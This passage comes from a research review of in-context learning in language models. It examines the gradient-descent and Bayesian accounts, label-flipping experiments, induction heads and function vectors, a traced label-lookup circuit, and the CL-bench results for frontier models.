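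Comparing outputs is more informative. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one to eight examples and compared the fine-tuned model's ten most probable next tokens with those of the prompted model. These overlapped less than the top ten tokens from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning was also usually less accurate than prompting. On the news dataset, it reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%. Shen and colleagues suggest that a prompted model may recognise the task and use what it already knows about it, whereas fine-tuning on so few examples overfits.

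However, two fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B also had little overlap with each other when their learning rates and training lengths differed. A low overlap with prompting is therefore good evidence against those particular forms of fine-tuning, but it cannot rule out gradient descent in general. The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was about the same in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, as in LLaMA-7B. None of the models in these three studies of gradient descent is newer than 2023.

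### Gradient descent on an inner model

The most serious reply is that most comparisons on real language models use gradient descent to adjust the transformer's own weights, whereas in the constructed transformers it adjusts the coefficients of a small regression model that exists only during the forward pass. Deutch and colleagues warn that these are very different procedures, even though both are called gradient descent. A language model could fit a small classifier to the features of its examples and still behave nothing like a fine-tuned copy of itself.

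Shen and colleagues tried to cover this possibility by fine-tuning only the value matrix of a single layer, in either the middle or the end of the network. The gaps between fine-tuning and prompting were similar. They acknowledge that they could not search every part of the network. The coefficients of an inner model also need not be part of the network's weights. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, for example, later coefficients appear only indirectly, through the errors stored in the example tokens.

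No experiment can count against the gradient descent hypothesis if the inner model, its inputs and its loss are all left unspecified. Dherin and colleagues pointed out that any sequence of weight changes is gradient descent on some loss chosen afterwards. Specifying these choices in advance makes the hypothesis testable. For example, the claim could be that certain layers take gradient steps on a linear classifier whose inputs are the vectors from an earlier layer. This would predict how fast the error falls from layer to layer, how much each example's answer affects the prediction, and what happens when an experimenter changes the stored errors. If the step size is fixed, it would also predict overshooting on unusually large inputs.

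Researchers have made and tested such predictions for small regression networks, but none of the three studies of language models specified an inner model in this much detail. These studies provide good evidence that prompting is not equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning, but very little evidence either way on whether it performs gradient descent on an inner model.

### The martingale test

Sensitivity to order is a problem for the Bayesian account too. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of the examples, and a product is the same in any order. Statisticians call data exchangeable if the probability of a dataset does not depend on the order of its items. By de Finetti's theorem, a predictor that treats its data as exchangeable behaves, under mild conditions, as though it had a prior over hidden tasks and updated it by Bayes' rule. Researchers can therefore test for this kind of Bayesian inference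 without knowing the prior.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a test in which the model continues the data itself. A Bayesian who starts with a flat prior over a coin's bias and sees three heads in four flips predicts heads on the next flip with probability $(3+1)/(4+2) = 2/3$. If the Bayesian simulates that flip and treats the result as real, the next prediction rises to 5/7 after heads (probability 2/3) or falls to 4/7 after tails (probability 1/3), so the average prediction is still 2/3.

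A simulated flip contains no new information about the coin, so it should not change the prediction on average. This is the martingale property. For data $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ and any number of steps $k$, it requires

$$p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_n) = p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_n)$$

A violation matters in practice if, for example, a drug company uses a language model to fill in outcomes for patients still missing from a trial. The drug's estimated effect could then depend on the order in which the model generates the patients, even though that order is irrelevant.

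Falck and colleagues checked whether the average of the generated data drifted, and whether the relationship between one generated item and a later one depended on the distance between them. They compared the results with the range a reference Bayesian model produced in the same test. They tested GPT-3 (2020), GPT-3.5 (2022), and Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4 (all 2023), but did not run every test on every model.

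| Data | Items observed | Items generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the Bayesian range, except for GPT-4 |
| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Numbers from a normal distribution | 100 | 50 | Clear violations in every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Short texts about symptoms and disease | 80 | 40 | Violations in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

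GPT-3.5 also departed from the Bayesian reference in other settings with normally distributed numbers. On coin flips it did better than GPT-4 but worse than the large version of GPT-3. Falck and colleagues suggest that the cause may be instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. This would fit the theory, which derives Bayesian behaviour from next-token prediction and does not cover later training.

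They also measured the models' uncertainty about the coin's bias. For a Bayesian, four times as many flips should roughly halve the spread of plausible values. The spread shrank more slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, but closer to the Bayesian rate for GPT-3 and Mistral-7B.

### How much the violations refute

Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. Their evidence refutes exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data, but an approximately Bayesian model could fail some of their tests. If a model has a 1% chance of a lapse at each step, 63% of runs with 100 generated items contain at least one, compared with 22% of runs with 25. Falck and colleagues recognised this problem, so they concentrated on short runs and designed the tests to withstand outliers. The violations on normally distributed numbers are therefore stronger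 evidence than those in long runs of coin flips.

A model can also fail the test because it does not treat the data as exchangeable. Order usually matters in text, and a list of numbers may well have a trend. A Bayesian whose prior includes trends would expect later numbers to differ from the next one, and would fail the test despite applying Bayes' rule correctly. Even Xie and colleagues' Bayesian theory describes documents in which order matters. The result shows that these models don't treat the data as a statistician would, but it doesn't rule out a broader Bayesian account in which the model also gives some probability to order mattering.

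### The price of order sensitivity

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept the violations and ask how much they harm the predictions. Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.7, and a model gives 0.6 for one order of the past flips and 0.8 for the other. The average of its two predictions is exactly right, but a user who shows it only one order loses about 0.036 bits of accuracy per prediction. Chlon and colleagues proved that the loss always splits in this way:

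$$\text{average loss of one order} = \text{loss of the averaged prediction} + \text{cost of using one order}$$

Both losses measure the excess over the Bayesian prediction, and the cost is zero only if every order gives the same prediction.

The tests used Qwen2.5 models from 2024 with 7 and 14 billion weights. After 256 observations with two possible outcomes, the excess loss was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 bits for the larger one. With four possible outcomes, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These figures are small, but almost any sensible method of counting gives nearly the same prediction after 256 observations.

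Short prompts separate the methods better. A predictor that uses observed frequencies gives zero probability to an unseen outcome. After four observations, the order-averaged predictions of both models were much closer to the Bayesian prediction than to this rule. They were about as close to a rule that adds one to every count, which is itself the Bayesian prediction for a flat prior, as to the Bayesian prediction used in the comparison. The models therefore give unseen outcomes some probability, as a Bayesian would, but so does any reasonable smoothing rule.

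Chlon and colleagues found a part of Qwen2.5-7B's intermediate vectors that carries the counts of heads and tails, and copied it from one prompt into another with different counts. This closed about 88% of the gap between the two predictions, whereas copying random parts of the same size had almost no effect. The result suggests that the model uses the counts, which are all that a Bayesian predictor needs from a series of coin flips.

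They also traced the order sensitivity to the position information that tells a transformer where each token is. When they restarted the position numbers at every example, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions varied 21 times less across orderings of the examples, although the loss rose slightly. On another task, where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. Language models need position information for most text, so some sensitivity to irrelevant order may be a side effect of being able to use it.

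On the ordinary questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, averaging over 16 orders of the examples reduced the loss by only 0.002 and left accuracy at about 70%. This defence weakens the Bayesian claim but keeps it measurable, because anyone can calculate how far a model's predictions are from a specified Bayesian reference. But the weaker claim is only about predictions, and models can come close to the Bayesian prediction without representing a prior or a posterior.

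### Language models against Gaussian processes

Coin flips require a model to estimate only one number. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, 2026) tested a language model on the harder task of learning a whole function. They drew functions from Gaussian processes, gave the model up to 49 input-output pairs as text, and asked for the output at a new input.

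A Gaussian process's kernel specifies how closely a function's values at two inputs are related. The squared exponential kernel produces very smooth functions, and the Matérn-1/2 kernel produces jagged ones. Each kernel also has a length scale, the distance over which values stay related. Akata and colleagues tested length scales of 1 and 8 for inputs between 0 and 29.

They compared the language models' learning curves, which show the error after each number of examples, with those of two other methods. One is Gaussian process regression with the right kernel, which gives the Bayesian prediction and so should have the lowest possible average error. The other repeats the answer of the nearest example. As the number of examples grew, the errors of Qwen-3 models, released in 2025, generally approached those of Gaussian process regression and stayed well below those of the nearest-example rule.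 The versions with 14 and 32 billion weights performed about equally well, and both did better than the one with 8 billion.

The nearest-example rule is easy to beat with the paper's settings, where the function and the noise both have a variance of 0.001. Always predicting zero would give an average squared error of 0.002, and copying the nearest answer cannot do better, because the copied answer and the new one each contain their own noise. Approaching Gaussian process regression is therefore better evidence of learning than beating this rule.

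The result also depends on the model family. Among the Llama models, only the 2024 model with 70 billion weights occasionally beat the nearest-example rule. Google's Gemma-3 models did better than the Llama models. Two Mistral models did very poorly, and the larger seemed to do worse than the smaller.

### What language models assume about functions

Akata and colleagues then tried to work out which kinds of functions the models are biased toward. They calculated how probable each model's predictions would be under Gaussian processes with different kernels. For functions of a single input, the Matérn-1/2 kernel, which produces jagged functions, fitted best for every model family in this comparison. This would suggest that language models are biased toward rougher functions than people are.

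Much of this apparent preference comes from the method. Kernels for jagged functions produce wider ranges of plausible predictions, so almost any prediction looks more probable under them. A prediction 0.5 away from the expected value is five standard deviations out under a kernel with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only one under a kernel with a standard deviation of 0.5. Akata and colleagues confirmed the problem by testing actual Gaussian processes, and found that even predictions from one with the smooth kernel scored higher under the jagged kernel. After they corrected for the different widths, smoother kernels fitted Qwen-3's predictions better in some cases. Short length scales still fitted better than long ones, so a preference for functions that change over short distances may be real.

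Training can change these assumptions. When Akata and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight Qwen-3 model on smooth functions, its errors moved closer to those of Gaussian process regression, and its predictions became more probable under the smooth kernel. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, its predictions on jagged functions often fitted the kernels worse than before. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for small errors, improved the fit on both kinds of function. Panwar and colleagues had also found that training data determined which functions their small transformers favoured.

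Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 are the newest models in these studies of the two theories, and only GPT-4 was a leading commercial model when researchers tested it.

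## Whether pretrained language models recognise known tasks or learn new ones

A language model that labels film reviews correctly may have recognised a familiar task or learned the labelling from the examples in its prompt. Both would produce the same answers, so researchers alter the labels so that recognition and learning would produce different ones.

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced each example's correct label with one drawn at random from the task's labels. They used 26 datasets for tasks such as sentiment analysis and question answering, and put 16 examples in each prompt. They tested six language models, ranging from GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. On average, random labels lowered scores by only 2.6 percentage points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice questions. A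 method that learned the task from the examples alone would have done no better than guessing.

Other features of the examples mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with unrelated sentences, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in three of four settings. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label from the input. Scores also hardly improved with more than eight examples. The examples seemed mainly to show what kind of text and answer to expect, which is enough to identify a familiar task. This fits Wies and colleagues' guarantee, which holds even for random labels.

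However, random labels mislead a learner less than they seem to, because correct and wrong labels tend to cancel out. In the earlier example with a normal and a flipped sentiment task, each correct label divides the odds of the flipped task by nine, and each wrong label multiplies them by nine. Eight correct and eight wrong labels leave the odds unchanged, so a Bayesian learner that takes every label into account would answer as if it had seen none of them.

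Prompts in which every label is wrong are a better test, because 16 such labels would lead this learner to infer the flipped task even if its prior for that task were one in a million. Min and colleagues ran this test on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and on MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large meta-trained on sets of examples. In three of four cases, the models kept at least 92% of the improvement they had gained from correct examples. The exception was GPT-J on classification, which lost nearly 10 points. These models apparently relied very little on the labels.

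The averages include several models that were hardly better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much on those datasets. GPT-3, by far the largest model, was tested on only six of the datasets.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that larger models do follow the labels. They flipped every label in the prompt but scored the answers against the correct labels, so a model that follows its examples should score well below 50%. On six two-class datasets with 16 examples per class, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Accuracy in Google's PaLM family fell as low as 31%, while small models barely changed their answers.

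Size is not the only factor that affects how models respond to flipped labels. The accuracy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, fell to about 50% but no lower, so the flipped labels cancelled its prior knowledge without reversing its answers. PaLM gives the cleanest comparison of sizes because its three versions had the same training data, while the sizes of OpenAI's later models are not public. Instruction tuning also made a difference, since the instruction-tuned versions of PaLM never scored clearly below 50%, even when every label was flipped.

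Flipping the labels makes the examples contradict what the label words mean. In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues removed that meaning by using "foo" and "bar" as labels. Small models lost much of their accuracy, while large ones lost little. On a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters did no better than chance, the 540-billion-parameter version did well above it, and OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored over 80%.

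Prior knowledge still affects models' predictions in long prompts. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested models with as many examples as fit in the context, and most did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones.

### Recognition without size, learning with it

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) combined these approaches in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* to measure task recognition and task learning separately. With random labels, a model can only recognise the task. To measure task learning, they removed all wording that described the task and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols. They reassigned these labels to the classes at random for every prompt, because even "0" turned out to have a negative association. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights,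 on 16 classification datasets.

With random labels, accuracy was about the same at every model size and every number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, given eight examples, was about 10 points more accurate than guessing. With abstract labels, small models did poorly regardless of the number of examples, but large models improved steadily as they were given more. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate with abstract labels as with the real ones. LLaMA with 65 billion weights did not come as close. Every model family improved more slowly on logical relations between sentences than on sentiment.

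Wei and colleagues had grouped the same 175-billion-weight GPT-3 with the small models because it could not reverse its answers. So attaching a new label to a concept seems easier than overriding the meaning of an old one.

A model can use new labels while learning very little. If it already separates good reviews from bad ones, it only has to learn from the examples which group is called "0" and which "1", which is a single bit of information. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model which maps abstract labels back onto concepts from training may be doing an advanced form of task recognition. The small transformers that Wang, Wang and colleagues trained could also use new labels but failed when the rule changed, so a new rule is a harder test than a new label.

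### The formal definition of learning

De Wynter tested whether models can pick up rules from examples, and began by asking whether this would count as learning. The argument uses a version of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard definition in the theory of machine learning. A learner $f$ sees labelled examples drawn from a distribution $P$. It has learned the task if, for a test set $E$,

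$$\Pr\big[\text{error}(f, E) \le \varepsilon\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

where error is the share of wrong answers, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both below one half. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the learner must get at least 90% of the answers right on at least 95% of test sets. In de Wynter's version, this has to hold even if the test set comes from a different distribution $Q$.

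A language model with examples in its prompt takes in a new input and returns a label, so it can serve as $f$. The definition doesn't restrict how a learner works or where it stores what it has learned, so frozen weights don't rule out learning. The argument shows that the definition can be applied to in-context learning, but whether a particular model meets the bound on a particular task has to be measured.

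De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, all released in 2023 or 2024, on nine artificial tasks. A program generated the data, and prompts contained up to 100 examples. About 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 95%. The table compares the best average over the models with the best single model and the best of three conventional methods: decision trees, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

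| Task | Average of models | Best model | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 96% | 87% |
| Does a path visit every point of a graph once? | 89% | 93% | not tested |
| Is a vending machine's final balance right? | 81% | 94% | 84% |
| Is the number of zeros even? | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Do these moves join two parts of a maze path? | 77% | 83% | not tested |
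| Do these operations on a stack give this result? | 73% | 92% | 72% |
| Do these moves solve the maze? | 63% | 70% | not tested |
| Is the second half of the string the first half reversed? | 61% | 77% | 72% |
| Calculate the vending machine's balance | 16% | 20% | not tested |

Accuracy rose with the number of examples and usually peaked at 50 or 100, far more than the handful used in many earlier tests. In prompts without instructions, accuracy at joining the parts of a maze path rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with 100. Part of this rise came from the examples showing the models how to format an answer. Guessing "yes" or "no" would score about 50%, but the models scored 9% with two examples because de Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as errors.

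In a further experiment, replacing the instructions with random words made almost no difference on the zero-counting task (80%) or the "abcabb" task (92%) when there were enough examples, so the examples alone could be sufficient. But in another, GPT-4o did at least as well on average when every example had a negative label. An ordinary classifier would learn only to answer "no" from such examples, so GPT-4o must have relied on the instructions or on prior knowledge.

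The artificial symbols made it unlikely that the models had seen the data before. But counting parity, reversing strings and simulating a stack are standard exercises in computer science, so a model could recognise such a rule from its examples and apply what it already knew about it.

### Would ordinary algorithms pass?

De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but that it is not robust and has limited ability to generalise across tasks. The abstract on de Wynter's Microsoft page is milder and describes in-context learning as "an effective learning paradigm" that is limited on unseen tasks. The negative conclusion is based on the findings that accuracy fell when the test data changed and differed widely between similar tasks.

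De Wynter changed the test data by altering the probabilities in the program that generated it, which also made many of the inputs longer. In the reversal task, the average string grew from 86 to 567 characters. Across all tasks and prompts, accuracy fell by about 0.6 points for each of four steps away from the examples, or two to three points in total. It fell more with chain-of-thought prompts, where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. GPT-4o lost about 11 points with these prompts. The overall figure somewhat understates the decline because it includes prompts with few or no examples, where accuracy was already low, but the decline was still gradual.

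Conventional learning algorithms would fail the same test, since they also got worse under these shifts on every task except zero-counting. The test is stricter than the standard PAC definition of learning, which draws the training and test data from the same distribution. A decision tree trained on short strings has no guarantee of accuracy on strings six times as long, but decision trees are still considered a learning method.

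De Wynter trained the conventional methods on 2,000 examples but gave the language models at most 100. The best language model still beat the conventional methods on four of the five tasks where both had scores.

Uneven accuracy is better evidence against generality. The models averaged 94% at finding "abcabb" and 63% at checking maze solutions, although a simple machine with a fixed number of states can do either task. But such tasks may still differ greatly in how hard they are to learn from 100 examples, and the conventional methods' scores also varied, from 72% to 95%. The four models, like the conventional methods, were far from learning every simple rule.

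Except with chain-of-thought prompts, the models could produce only three tokens, so they had to compute each answer in very few forward passes. De Wynter excluded reasoning models, which routinely write out long intermediate steps, and expects them to do better but still have some of the same weaknesses.

### Induction heads in language models

Researchers cannot tell how a model arrives at its answers from its behaviour alone, so they have also looked for the parts of the network that use the examples. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for much of in-context learning in models of every size.

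"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" first examined small networks with one to three attention layers. Early in training, the gap between the loss on the 50th and the 500th token of a text widened abruptly, and induction heads appeared at the same time. Disabling these heads in the trained networks reduced the gap, which is causal evidence that they help small networks use long contexts.

The evidence is weaker in large models. Their feed-forward layers make it much harder to trace a circuit through the weights, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads in these models only by their copying behaviour on repeated sequences. They argued that the same heads also do something more general, such as matching similar items instead of identical ones. A 2024 survey, *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, judged that the induction-head theory explained transformers with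 two attention layers well but needed more ablations and left out the feed-forward layers.

### Vectors that trigger a task

In 2023, research groups led by Roee Hendel and Eric Todd independently found a different mechanism. Each group extracted a single vector from a model's processing of prompts with examples, and adding that vector makes the model perform the task without any examples. Hendel's group called it a task vector, and Todd's group called it a function vector.

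Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, describe how to find the attention heads that carry such a vector. Suppose the task is to give the opposite of a word. The experimenter runs the model on 100 prompts, each with ten pairs of opposites, and averages the output of head $a$ over the prompts. The average $\bar a$ keeps what the prompts have in common and loses the particular words. The experimenter then shuffles the answers in a prompt, so that its examples no longer show the task, and replaces the head's output with $\bar a$. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer $y$:

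$$S(a) = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a := \bar a) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the head scores 0.2. The heads with the highest scores are called function vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt compared function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both kinds. But heads' scores for the two kinds were correlated, and a typical function vector head ranked in about the top tenth of all heads for induction. So some of the damage from removing induction heads could come from losing heads that do both jobs.

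To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top function vector heads, and vice versa. They measured accuracy on 19 language tasks with ten examples each. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function vector heads lowered it much more, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

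This is compatible with Olsson and colleagues' measurements. When Yin and Steinhardt measured in-context learning by the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens instead of by accuracy on tasks, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models. Copying earlier phrases evidently helps a model predict ordinary text but doesn't contribute much to its performance on tasks specified by examples.

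Induction heads and function vector heads may still be related. Many function vector heads behaved like induction heads early in training and changed later, and the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism.

### Does a task vector mean recognition?

For a task such as finding opposites, the vector must work largely by recognition. Ten pairs of words cannot contain the opposites of thousands of other words, so those must come from the weights, and the vector only selects which of the model's abilities to apply.

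But a vector can also encode something the model has just learned, such as the coefficients of a new linear rule. The task vectors that Gibson and colleagues found in small networks could likewise work for both new and stored Markov chains. A better test is whether vectors taken from unfamiliar tasks work as well as those from familiar ones.

Todd's group reported that adding function vectors for known tasks can, to some extent, produce a vector that triggers a more complex task. For example, one might combine "take the last item in the list" with "name the capital". If the combination was not in the model's training data, the model is doing more than choosing from a fixed list of tasks. But both parts are known tasks, so combining them extends the model's range without giving it a new basic ability.

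*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) used causal tests to find where a model stores what it has taken from the examples. The tests found sparse circuits that differed from task to task, and replaying the circuits' effects as "task operators" let the model do the task without examples. These differences fit recognition better than one procedure applied to every task, but they do not rule out such a procedure, which might use different features for different tasks.

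### A circuit for new labels

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives the most complete account so far of one kind of task learning. Its prompts label short sentences with arbitrary words, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments, and usually contain up to 12 examples. The three models studied, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, have 3 to 4 billion weights and no instruction tuning.

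The circuit works as a lookup. In the middle layers, about twenty attention heads copy the class of each sentence into the vector at the label that follows it. The vector at "bar" then contains both the label and the information that it followed a complaint. At the end of the prompt, other heads compute the class of the new sentence. About ninety heads in the upper layers compare this class with the ones stored at the labels and copy the labels that match. Another group of heads counteracts the model's tendency to favour the most recent label.

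Gao and Gao tested each step by moving internal vectors between prompts that were identical except in one place. They measured the effect on the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 1 nat means the right label is about 2.7 times as probable as the wrong one. In Qwen3-4B, changing one example sentence to the other class while keeping its label shifted the margin by 2.87 nats, and 2.35 nats of that shift passed through the attention keys at the labels. Swapping in a different sentence of the same class shifted the margin by only 0.08 nats. So the circuit uses the class of each example and almost nothing else about it.

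Gao and Gao found no step that resembled a gradient update. Their circuit's readout is a sum of the example labels, each weighted by how well its example matches the query. A single gradient step from zero also has this form, but nothing in their circuit corrects the errors of a first guess.

They also measured how the lookup responds to more examples. If $n$ of the $N$ examples belong to the query's class, a matching head should give them the share

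$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N-n) + r}$$

of its attention. Here $L$ measures how strongly the head prefers matching labels, and $r$ covers everything else in the prompt. With $L = 2$, $r = 20$ and 12 examples, the share is 0.63 if six examples match and 0.33 if only two do. Fitted separately to each head, the formula was accurate to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B.

For prompts with 18 examples, however, it overestimated attention for over 90% of the heads. One head gave matching examples a total of 0.18 of its attention when there were six and 0.19 when there were nine. Adding examples mostly split the same attention among more of them, so such a head behaves more like an average over the examples than a running total of the evidence. A Bayesian learner would instead become more certain with every example that fits.

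### Old concepts under new names

The circuit can attach a new label to a class only if the model already represents that class. Gao and Gao found rules that the models did not learn from any number of examples tested, including rules about digits, the third letter of a word, and whether a count was odd or even. None of these properties had a simple linear representation at the point where the model answers. When the researchers manually wrote the class into the vectors at the labels, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. The rest of the circuit could use the class once it was there, but the examples did not cause the model to compute it.

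We would expect this limit from von Oswald and colleagues' construction with a feed-forward layer, where the features are also fixed in the weights. It puts success with "foo" and "bar" between recognition and learning. The association between label and class is new, because no training text could have supplied it, but the model acquired the class itself during pretraining.

The limit may be less severe in larger models with longer prompts. GPT-4o reached 90% on de Wynter's zero-counting task. The best results on that task needed 100 examples, many more than Gao and Gao used. Some of de Wynter's best prompts also included instructions, so the two results are not directly comparable.

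Gao and Gao also used the explanation of the circuit to make a prediction about training. In the pretrained models, the lookup is weak unless at least one label appears twice in the prompt. A four-layer transformer trained from scratch on the labelling task learned the lookup but not this restriction, because looking up the answer always helped prediction in its training data. When they changed the data so that labels appearing only once were useless for prediction, the restriction emerged in all four networks that learned the task. The training data thus affected when a network uses the examples in its prompt, as well as whether it can.

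### Why larger models follow flipped labels

Gao and Gao used the same method to explain the results of Wei and colleagues. They ran each prompt twice on four sizes of Qwen3, once with meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food" and once with these labels swapped. Half the sum of the two margins is the part that follows the examples, and half the difference is the part that follows the meaning of the words.

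| Weights | Margin, normal labels | Margin, flipped labels | Part that follows the examples | Part that follows word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

In the smallest model, prior knowledge and the response to the examples are almost equally strong, so they cancel out when the labels are flipped, and the model favours neither label. Both grow with model size, so recognition does not disappear as learning improves, but the response to the examples grows faster. At 8 billion weights, the label that the flipped examples support is nearly three times as probable as the other.

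Instruction tuning multiplied both parts by about 2.5 in the 4-billion-weight model, so their ratio stayed nearly the same. Wei and colleagues had found that instruction tuning strengthened prior knowledge more than learning from examples, but they studied much larger models and used different training.

These results cover only two-class tasks with short sentences, in models of at most 8 billion weights. A lookup over known concepts explains how such models can use new names for familiar things. Tasks that require several steps, or a concept the model has to construct from the prompt, would need some further mechanism that nobody has yet traced in this much detail.

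## What frontier models can learn from their context

The circuit that Gao and Gao traced can attach a new label to a concept the model already has. Users of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, often want more. They might give a model an unfamiliar manual and expect it to follow the procedures. The benchmark CL-bench, released in February 2026, tests this ability with material absent from training.

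### Laws, manuals and data written for a test

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, had experts write 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. To keep the answers out of the training data, the experts invented some of the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, altered real documents, and drew on obscure or recent sources. The input for a task averages about 10,000 tokens.

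Ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The table shows the results for five of them.

| Model | All tasks | Specialist knowledge | Rule systems | Procedures | Discovery and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 25.3% | 23.7% | 23.8% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 23.7% | 19.0% | 22.6% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 18.6% | 17.2% | 21.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 15.5% | 17.7% | 16.4% | 10.1% |
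| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 13.6% | 13.8% | 14.2% | 8.0% |

Models solved an average of about 12% of the tasks in the last category, which require finding patterns in data or working within a simulated environment. Dou and colleagues conclude that working out a law from data is harder than applying a stated rule, but their finer breakdown makes this less certain. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, above its overall rate, but only 16.8% of those based on observational data. Most models solved fewer than 11% of the simulation tasks. This category also has the longest inputs on average.

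When Dou and colleagues removed the contexts from 1,000 tasks, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of them. The tasks therefore require the context, but they don't always require the model to learn a new method. For example, one context lists an electron's positions over time, and the task is to find the angle at which the electron entered a magnetic field. Solving it requires the data but only standard physics. Dou and colleagues say that the knowledge is new while the reasoning abilities come from the model.

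CL-bench also doesn't vary the amount of evidence in a context, so it can't show whether answers improve as evidence accumulates. Kirsch and colleagues define a learning algorithm by that improvement.

### What all-or-nothing scoring does

A model can score low even when its answers are mostly right, because an answer counts only if GPT-5.1 judges that it meets every criterion for the task. Experts wrote an average of 16.6 criteria per task. If a model met each criterion independently with probability $p$, it would solve a share $p^{16.6}$ of the tasks. With $p = 0.9$, this is 17%, almost exactly the average score. With $p = 0.95$, it would be 43%.

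In the electron task, for example, GPT-5.2 calculated the correct angle, 27.0 degrees, but failed because it didn't justify its assumption about the direction of the field or state the units of the position data. This looks more like a success than a failure at learning from the context.

Real errors are not independent, however. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a sequel with 405 tasks about everyday material such as group chats and workout logs, tested ten models. The best, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of the tasks under the strict rule, and the average was 13.8%. Under a more lenient rule that requires meeting only 60% of the criteria, GPT-5.4 passes about 77%.

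Almost a quarter of GPT-5.4's answers failed the lenient rule. If errors were independent, almost all would have passed, because a strict score of 19.3% on tasks with about 13 criteria each would mean that the model met about 88% of the criteria. Its answers therefore seem to include a large group that is mostly right but incomplete and a smaller group that is badly wrong.

Dou and colleagues did not measure how well people do on CL-bench. Without a human score, it is hard to know whether a score of 23.7% reflects poor learning or very demanding criteria.

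### Ignored instructions and long texts

About 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers on CL-bench broke a formatting instruction, an error that has little to do with learning. Many of these answers had other errors too, but even if none did, perfect formatting would have raised the model's score only to about 51%. Content errors were more common, with 55% of the failed answers ignoring something in the context and 62% applying something incorrectly.

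In one task, a user asks for an urgent drone delivery and tells the model to bypass the safety checks with a function that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro recognized that the function wasn't in the manual and refused to use it. But its alternative plan left out the mandatory airspace request and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. The model evidently used the manual to reject a wrong step but didn't put together a complete procedure from it.

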